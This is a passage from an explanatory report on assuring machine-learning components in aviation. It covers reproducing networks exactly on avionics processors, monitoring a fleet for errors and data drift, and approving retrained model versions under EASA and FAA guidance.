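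The processor can also change the result. Some processors have an instruction that multiplies and adds in one step and rounds only once. On the three-digit computer, 1.23 × 4.56 is 5.6088, which rounds to 5.61, and subtracting 5.60 leaves 0.01. The combined instruction gives 0.0088, which is more accurate but differs from what the tested model would have given.

#### Allowing a small difference

One way to deal with rounding is to set a limit on it. For any input,

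|true value − rebuilt model| ≤ |true value − trained model| + |trained model − rebuilt model|

If the two models never differ by more than ε, rebuilding the model can add at most ε to the average error. In the 2025 study, the average error was 0.053 and the requirement was 0.07, which left room for a difference of 0.017. The team calculated the permitted difference for eight measures of accuracy and used the smallest, 0.008. It then tried several number formats:

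| Number format | Largest difference from the trained model | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, on an avionics processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integers | 0.002 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | Yes |
| bfloat16, a 16-bit format with less precision | 0.02 | No |
| 12-bit integers | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integers | 0.03 | No |

These are the largest differences found on the test samples, and other inputs might produce larger ones. Valot and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future work could prove that the differences stay within a limit, or bound the probability that they exceed it.

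The same method would work for the runway aid. Suppose a detection counts as correct when every corner is within 5 pixels of its true position, and rebuilding the network moves corners by at most 0.2 pixels. If the developer counts only detections within 4.8 pixels as correct when testing the trained network, the measured success rate also holds for the rebuilt one. (These numbers are illustrative.)

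#### Requiring identical outputs

In the 2026 study, Valot and colleagues required the outputs to match the trained model's bit for bit. They tried nine combinations of compiler, compiler settings and number format across two avionics processors. Eight matched on every test input. The ninth failed because its compiler used the combined multiply-and-add instruction, and a stricter compiler setting fixed it. With an exact match, the developer can carry over the trained model's accuracy results without an error allowance, although here too the comparison covers only the inputs tried.

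Values inside a network can also grow too large for their number format. The original recurrent design set no upper limit on some of these values, so the team replaced several functions with ones that cut off values below 0 or above 1. This changes the model, so the developer has to measure its accuracy again and may have to train it further. The team then passed ranges of values through the network, as in the two-neuron example in the section on proofs, and showed that every intermediate value fits the chosen format. Unlike the comparison of outputs, this check covers every permitted input.

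#### Running on time

The estimator must produce an answer within one millisecond. Valot and colleagues timed it on both processors and found it fast enough. It helps that the program's loops run the same number of times whatever the input.

Measured times alone are not enough for approval, because a program can take longer when the data it needs are not in the processor's fast memory, or when another core is using the same connection to the main memory. Engineers therefore calculate a worst-case execution time, an upper limit with margins for such delays. Valot and colleagues left out both that calculation and the out-of-distribution detector. The detector uses unsupervised learning, which EASA limits to DAL D, so it might be harder to approve than the estimator it protects.

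#### Why image networks are harder

A neural network that processes camera images needs far more arithmetic than a weight estimator, often too much for an ordinary avionics processor. Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues (2025), in *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator*, study a chip design specialised for multiplying matrices, and note that Daedalean uses an accelerator inspired by it. The usual compiler for this design transforms the network so many times that engineers struggle to trace the result back to the original. The team wrote a simpler compiler that saves the output of each step so that engineers can inspect it. The team has so far used it to run a small image network in simulators.

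The accelerator stores inputs and weights as 8-bit integers, so its outputs cannot exactly match those of a 32-bit network. A developer would have to either set an error allowance or round the network first and repeat the accuracy tests on the rounded version. The weight estimator exceeded its error allowance even at 12 bits. An image network may tolerate rounding better, but engineers have to measure the effect.

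### Why higher criticality remains open

| Project | Criticality | Strongest public evidence | Not shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway guidance | Low-risk pilot assistance; landing without a pilot also analysed | Flights with FAA staff on board | Results on a separate test set, or for the final version |
| PilotEye | DAL C | Two completed audits | Error rates; approval |
| Runway-sign classifier | DAL C | Compatibility with conventional assurance | Approval by an authority |
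| Weight estimator | DAL C (assumed) | Identical outputs on two avionics processors | Worst-case time; the out-of-distribution detector |

The runway guidance, PilotEye and the weight estimator are all designed cautiously. Their networks stay fixed in flight, and in at least the runway guidance and the weight estimator, ordinary software checks or processes the network's outputs. None of the projects has publicly shown that a learned component meets the requirements of DAL A or B.

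Flight tests from one project and hardware checks from another cannot be combined into a single case, because they apply to different products. An exact copy of the weight estimator gives no assurance about an accelerator running a traffic detector, and good landings in a Cessna do not show how well PilotEye detects gliders. The projects are more useful as examples of how to produce each kind of evidence, which the next applicant must then produce for its own system.

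Even the combined case would lack evidence about rare failures. The largest published test among the four has 4,288 samples. Showing that the hazardous failure rate is no higher than 10⁻⁷ per hour would take about 30 million hours without a failure. Copying the network exactly cannot supply that evidence, because the copy keeps the network's mistakes.

Christensen and colleagues report that standard verification and validation methods are insufficient above DAL C, and cite a review that found no single method sufficient at every level of criticality. Formal proofs, runtime monitors and restrictions on the system's design each meet only some of the objectives. An approval of PilotEye would show what evidence two authorities accept at DAL C. The same evidence would not be enough for DAL B, because on the large-aeroplane scale a hazardous failure condition must be a hundred times rarer than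 a major one.

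## Monitoring the fleet and approving changes to the model

Once the hypothetical runway aid is in service, its users will soon fly more approaches than its developer tested. The assurance case in the previous section relied on 3,000 approaches, while 50 aircraft that each fly 200 approaches a year will fly 10,000 in their first year. (All numbers for the aid and its fleet are illustrative.) The approaches flown in service can reveal errors that the tests missed and conditions that have changed since approval, but only if the aircraft record the right data and someone examines it.

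### Who has to watch, and what starts a correction

Aviation already has rules for equipment that turns out to be unsafe. In Europe, pilots must report certain serious occurrences and can report others voluntarily. The manufacturer must collect and investigate reports about its product, and tell the authority within 72 hours of identifying a possible unsafe condition. According to EASA's Issue 02 guidance, the authority decides whether the condition is unsafe, what owners must do about it and how soon. It then issues a legally binding airworthiness directive.

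Suppose a pilot reports that the runway aid pointed at a taxiway, and the manufacturer finds two similar cases at the same airport in its recordings. Within a week, EASA could order owners to stop using the aid at that airport, and the manufacturer could then take months to develop a better network. The FAA likewise expects to deal with learned components through the aircraft's existing continued operational safety programme, including when the operating environment moves outside the range the developer considered.

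Airlines also run flight-data monitoring programmes, which analyse recordings from routine flights for risky trends. EASA notes that the rules require them only for some large aeroplanes. Owners of light aircraft usually have no programme, so the aid's manufacturer would have to set one up and persuade owners to upload their data.

Occurrence reports depend on somebody noticing a problem. A pilot would notice a display pointing at a taxiway, but might not notice one that is consistently 5 metres off. EASA therefore wants applicants to choose metrics, target values, alarm thresholds and evaluation periods before approval. For the runway aid, an applicant could count the approaches on which the display goes blank, set a target of 10 in 10,000, and investigate if the count reaches 16. EASA also suggests repeating the original safety assessment with data from service to see whether the aid still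 meets its targets.

EASA's 2025 proposal includes similar duties. The agency told Halldale that organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. For the aid, these records would link each output to the versions of the network, software and runway database that produced it, and each alarm to the decision that followed.

None of this specifies how large a deviation should prompt action. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) finds that practical guidance for the operational phase is still vague and leaves much to developers and operators. EASA expects better methods to emerge from experience in service, but no one can gain that experience until authorities approve some products.

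### What to record when nobody knows the right answer

Like a runtime monitor, the manufacturer has no correct answers to compare the outputs with, so it has to combine several kinds of indirect evidence:

| Record | Use | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images | Finding out why an output was wrong | Large files |
| Corner positions, scores and displayed position | Finding jumps and slow trends | A steady error looks normal |
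| Monitor alerts and blank displays | Measuring how often the aid is unavailable | No trace of errors that the monitor misses |
| Pilot rejections | Finding displays that disagreed with the view outside | Pilots also turn away for other reasons, such as a controller's instruction |
| Raw satellite measurements | Calculating a precise track after the flight | No track if the signal was lost |

The precise track comes closest to the aircraft's true path. Engineers can often calculate it to within a fraction of a metre by combining the raw measurements with data from ground stations. This is much more precise than the GPS reference in the flights by the FAA and Daedalean. Subtracting the precise track from the displayed position gives the aid's error, provided the runway's coordinates are correct. If the aid and the comparison use the same wrong coordinates, the comparison won't reveal the resulting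 error.

Storage limits what the aircraft can keep. If each image has 1,024 by 768 pixels and one byte per pixel, the 770 images from one approach take up about 600 megabytes before compression. The corner positions and scores take up about 28 kilobytes. Over 10,000 approaches, the images take up about 6 terabytes, and the positions and scores less than 300 megabytes.

The aid could therefore keep all its outputs but only some images. EASA wants enough data to reconstruct the inputs and outputs during a deviation and, as far as possible, before it. A memory that always holds the last 30 seconds of images would allow this, because the aid could save them after an alert or a rejection. The aid should also save one randomly chosen image from every approach, which would take about 8 gigabytes a year for the whole fleet. Without these random images, the manufacturer would see only the cases that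 a pilot or monitor had flagged.

For accident investigation, EASA expects airborne systems to store data in crashworthy memory that retains it for long periods without power. Monitoring everyday performance doesn't require such memory. The recorder can be separate from the learned component.

#### Pilots' rights over the data

Recordings of how the aid performed also show how the pilot flew. EASA expects applicants to comply with data protection law and to tell users if the system records personal data. In Issue 02, it left further guidance on data ownership and use to Issue 03.

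The European Cockpit Association wants stronger protection for pilots' data. It told Halldale that manufacturers should use the data only with the pilots' collective consent, and never to punish them or for commercial gain through data aggregation. It also wants any use to stay within the scope of the system originally certified, and a legal agreement that compensates pilots collectively if their data have continuing commercial value. Checking the runway aid for errors would probably fit these terms, but it is less clear whether using the same images to train a new version for sale would.

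Protection from punishment also makes the data more reliable. Suppose the aid misleads pilots on one approach in 10,000, and owners upload half their ordinary approaches but, because they fear blame, only a tenth of those on which they followed a wrong display. The manufacturer would measure one error in 50,000 approaches. Removing pilots' names and letting an independent person control access to identities could reduce this bias, though investigators sometimes need to ask the pilot what happened.

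### Drift

The conditions around a frozen network still change. Data drift is a change in the inputs. An airport might install brighter runway lights, or the manufacturer might start selling the aid in a region where pale, dry ground surrounds the runways. Concept drift is a change in the right answer for a given input. If an airport moves the start of its runway 100 metres along and leaves the old markings visible, the network may keep finding the old start.

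An ageing camera causes data drift in one aircraft at a time, as its lens slowly clouds over and its images lose contrast. In a fleet of 50 aircraft, one bad camera barely changes the average, so the manufacturer should compare each aircraft's data with its own earlier data as well as checking the whole fleet.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a standard way to check whether two sets of measurements have different distributions. For the runway aid, it could compare the contrast of recent images with that of images from the approval tests:

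1. Engineers take one random image from each of n approaches in the tests and m recent approaches, and measure its contrast.
2. For every contrast value x, they calculate the share of images at or below x in each set. These shares are F(x) for the tests and G(x) for the recent approaches.
3. They find the largest gap between the two, D = max |F(x) − G(x)|.
4. They investigate if D > 1.36 √((n + m) / nm), which happens by chance about 5 per cent of the time if nothing has changed.

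With 2,000 test approaches and 500 recent ones, the limit for D is 0.068. If 30 per cent of the test images but 40 per cent of the recent ones have a contrast below some value, D is at least 0.10, so the manufacturer should investigate.

The 770 images from each approach are not independent, so using them all would set the limit misleadingly low, at about 0.002, and the test would raise alarms over meaningless differences. Testing ten image properties every month at the 5 per cent level would produce at least one false alarm in about 40 per cent of months, if the properties were independent. Setting each test at 0.5 per cent prevents most of these false alarms and raises the limit in the example to 0.087. Engineers should compare winter images with other winter images, because contrast changes with the seasons.

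The test can show that the images have changed, but not whether the network makes more errors on them. It can also miss concept drift completely, for example when an airport moves the start of its runway but the images look much the same. Comparing the aid's output with the precise track could reveal the resulting error, once someone has corrected the runway's coordinates in the reference data.

### How long it takes to notice more errors

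Counting errors directly avoids that problem, but it is slow when errors are rare. Suppose the manufacturer expects one error in 10,000 flights and reviews the count after every 100,000 flights. It then expects 10 errors per review. If errors occur independently, the chance of seeing at least 16 is

P(X ≥ 16) = 1 − Σ e^(−μ) μᵏ / k!, for k = 0 to 15

where μ is the expected number. With μ = 10 this is about 5 per cent, so an alarm at 16 errors would be false in about one review in 20. If the error rate has doubled, μ is 20 and the alarm goes off about 84 per cent of the time. About one doubling in six would still go unnoticed until a later review.

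For a large fleet this is a useful alarm, but for a small one it is almost worthless:

| Aircraft, at 200 flights a year each | Time to fly 100,000 flights |
|---|---|
| 10 | 50 years |
| 50 | 10 years |
| 500 | 1 year |
| 5,000 | 5 weeks |

For a small fleet, a shorter review period helps only if the error rate has risen a lot. The 50 aircraft fly 10,000 flights a year, on which the manufacturer expects one error. If the error rate has not changed, an alarm set at four errors would go off in about 2 per cent of years. It would detect a doubled rate only 14 per cent of the time, but a tenfold increase 99 per cent of the time. If the manufacturer checks a running total every month instead of once at the end of the period, it will get more false alarms unless it raises the threshold.

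All these figures are based on the assumption that the manufacturer counts every error. If pilots report 40 per cent of errors one year and 80 per cent the next, perhaps after a safety campaign, the number of reports doubles even though the aid is no worse.

A small fleet can get earlier warnings from measurements that every flight provides. Suppose the aid's sideways error varies from approach to approach by about 4 metres around an average of zero. After 100 approaches, which the fleet flies in about four days, the average is uncertain by only 0.4 metres, so a shift of 1 metre would probably stand out. The manufacturer still has to judge whether such a shift makes a dangerous error more likely, and rare errors can increase without any shift in the average. In a fleet of 50, the rate of misleading displays could therefore double without anyone knowing for a long time.

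### Updating the network

When monitoring finds a fault, the manufacturer should first check whether the network caused it, because a wrong runway width or a loose camera needs a different repair. If the network is at fault, an update could go as follows:

1. Engineers collect images of the condition that caused the errors. They use some runways for training and keep others for the test.
2. They retrain the network and run it alongside the old one on every earlier test. Repeating old tests to check that a change has broken nothing is called regression testing.
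3. They recalibrate the confidence scores and error margins and set the alert threshold again. A monitor that reads the network's internal signals also needs new ranges.
4. They convert the network for the avionics processor and compare the converted version with the trained one.
5. They apply for approval and, once they have it, install the update on a few aircraft before the rest.

A better overall score can hide new errors. Suppose engineers run both networks on one stored image from each of 10,000 approaches and use the precise tracks to judge the outputs:

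| | New network right | New network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old network right | 9,870 | 30 |
| Old network wrong | 50 | 50 |

The new network makes 80 errors, compared with 100 for the old one. The two networks disagree on 80 images, and only these help show which is better. The new network is right on 50 of them and the old one on 30. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3 per cent of the time, so the improvement is probably real.

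If 20 of the 30 new errors come from one airport, the update makes the aid worse for pilots based there, who may have learned to trust it. The manufacturer should therefore set a limit on new errors, overall and in each important condition, before running the comparison. Any new error that could mislead a pilot throughout an approach needs its own investigation, whatever the total.

Engineers can also run the new network in the background on aircraft in service, hiding its output so that pilots are not exposed to its mistakes. EASA expects a similar overlap when an organisation introduces AI for training crews. For the runway aid, a background trial would show how well the network performs with real cameras and weather.

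#### How much of the approval to repeat

Every new version needs its own assurance, but EASA's guidance shows which parts of the earlier work an applicant can reuse after four kinds of change:

| Change | Example for the runway aid | Main work to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | Use in a new region | Operating limits, data, most of the training and checks, tests on the avionics |
| Application | Finding helipads as well as runways | Almost everything |
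| Development environment | A newer version of the training software | Training and checks, tests on the avionics |
| Avionics platform | A new processor | Conversion and tests on the avionics |

The objectives for monitoring and recording apply again in all four cases. The list has no separate entry for the most likely update, which is to retrain the same network on more images for the same task and operating conditions. This update would probably need most of the work listed for a new installation.

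European rules also classify design changes as minor or major, and an approved design organisation can often approve minor changes itself. EASA says AI may need new criteria for this classification. For ordinary software, the number of changed lines gives some idea of what to retest, but retraining can alter every weight in a model without changing a line of code. Engineers can hold some layers fixed to limit how much the model changes, but they still have to test the retrained model.

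### Agreeing on changes in advance

A change plan agreed in advance would let a manufacturer make certain updates without a full new approval. The plan might allow the manufacturer to add training images for the same runway types and operating conditions. It might also specify the tests, the pass marks and how to return to the old version. The US Food and Drug Administration already accepts such plans for medical devices that use machine learning.

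The main argument for a plan is that waiting for approval leaves a known fault in service. The FAA recognises that data from service can expose deficiencies quickly, but that the need to assure each version limits how often a manufacturer can update the model. It wants proportionate assurance methods for revisions. The effect of waiting depends on the size of the fleet. If a fault misleads pilots on one approach in 10,000, a six-month delay means about 50 more misleading displays in a fleet of 5,000 aircraft, but only about one for every two such delays in a fleet of 50. Owners can often avoid the fault in the meantime by not using the aid in the condition that causes it.

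However, such a plan contains tests only for problems that its writers foresaw. Also, if the plan allows each update to increase the error rate in low sun by 0.2 percentage points, ten updates could increase it by 2 points, so the manufacturer should compare every version with the one that the authority originally approved. Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a bad update will pass. If each bad update has a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is about 40 per cent. The manufacturer would need fresh test images for each update, which removes part of the saving.

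A narrow plan seems reasonable for a low-criticality aid if the authority can inspect the results and stop an update. EASA's proposal calls for changes to be controlled and documented, and such a plan could meet that condition. The AI Act generally doesn't count changes planned at the first assessment as substantial modifications, but this rule is outside Chapter III, Section 2, the part EASA is responding to. A draft European standard for AI event logs, *prEN 18229-1*, has a separate heading for events that may indicate a substantial modification.

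Learning in operation, which EASA's proposal rules out, would remove the delay. A network could adjust to its own ageing camera or to newly painted markings within a few flights. But during an approach the aid has no correct answers to learn from, and the FAA warns that such a system could learn anomalous or inaccurate information and get worse. Each aircraft would also end up with a different network, so other aircraft's flights would no longer be evidence about it. At 200 flights a year, one aircraft would need 500 years to fly the 100,000 flights in the detection example. If aircraft instead send their recordings to the manufacturer, which trains one new version for all of them, they keep most of the benefit and engineers can still monitor the fleet as a whole.

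### Experience from systems in service

Maintenance offers the closest experience. According to the FAA, many maintenance concepts already use a digital twin, a computer model of a component that receives the same inputs as the real one. If the two start to behave differently, the operator calls for preventive maintenance. EASA's guidance includes worked examples of AI that schedules corrosion inspections and finds damage in images. Neither agency reports how often such systems miss a fault or how their accuracy changes over the years.

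Health monitoring is easier to check than a runway aid because a mechanic can open the component and look, but mechanics mostly open the components that the system flags. Suppose a system flags 20 of 1,000 parts, and 15 of the 20 are worn. Mechanics then know that five alarms were false, but not how many of the other 980 parts are worn. If they open 100 of those at random and find no wear, up to about 3 per cent of the 980, or 29 parts, could still be worn. These random inspections serve the same purpose as the random images from the runway aid.

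The FAA also cites the collision avoidance system ACAS X as an existing use of machine learning in aviation. But the decision tables in ACAS X don't use camera images, so experience with them would provide little evidence of how a network performs when its camera ages or runways are repainted.

Almost nothing has been published about how learned components that interpret camera images in the cockpit perform in service. AOPA reported in October 2025 that no authority had yet certified a safety-critical AI product for civil aviation. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected the first applications to be runway-overrun alerting and then traffic detection. EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said a traffic detector might be certified early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment once in service, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial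 intelligence concept paper*. It is unclear whether either application has since been approved. No manufacturer appears to have published error rates from a certified fleet, a case of drift that its monitoring caught, or a comparison of a network before and after an approved update.
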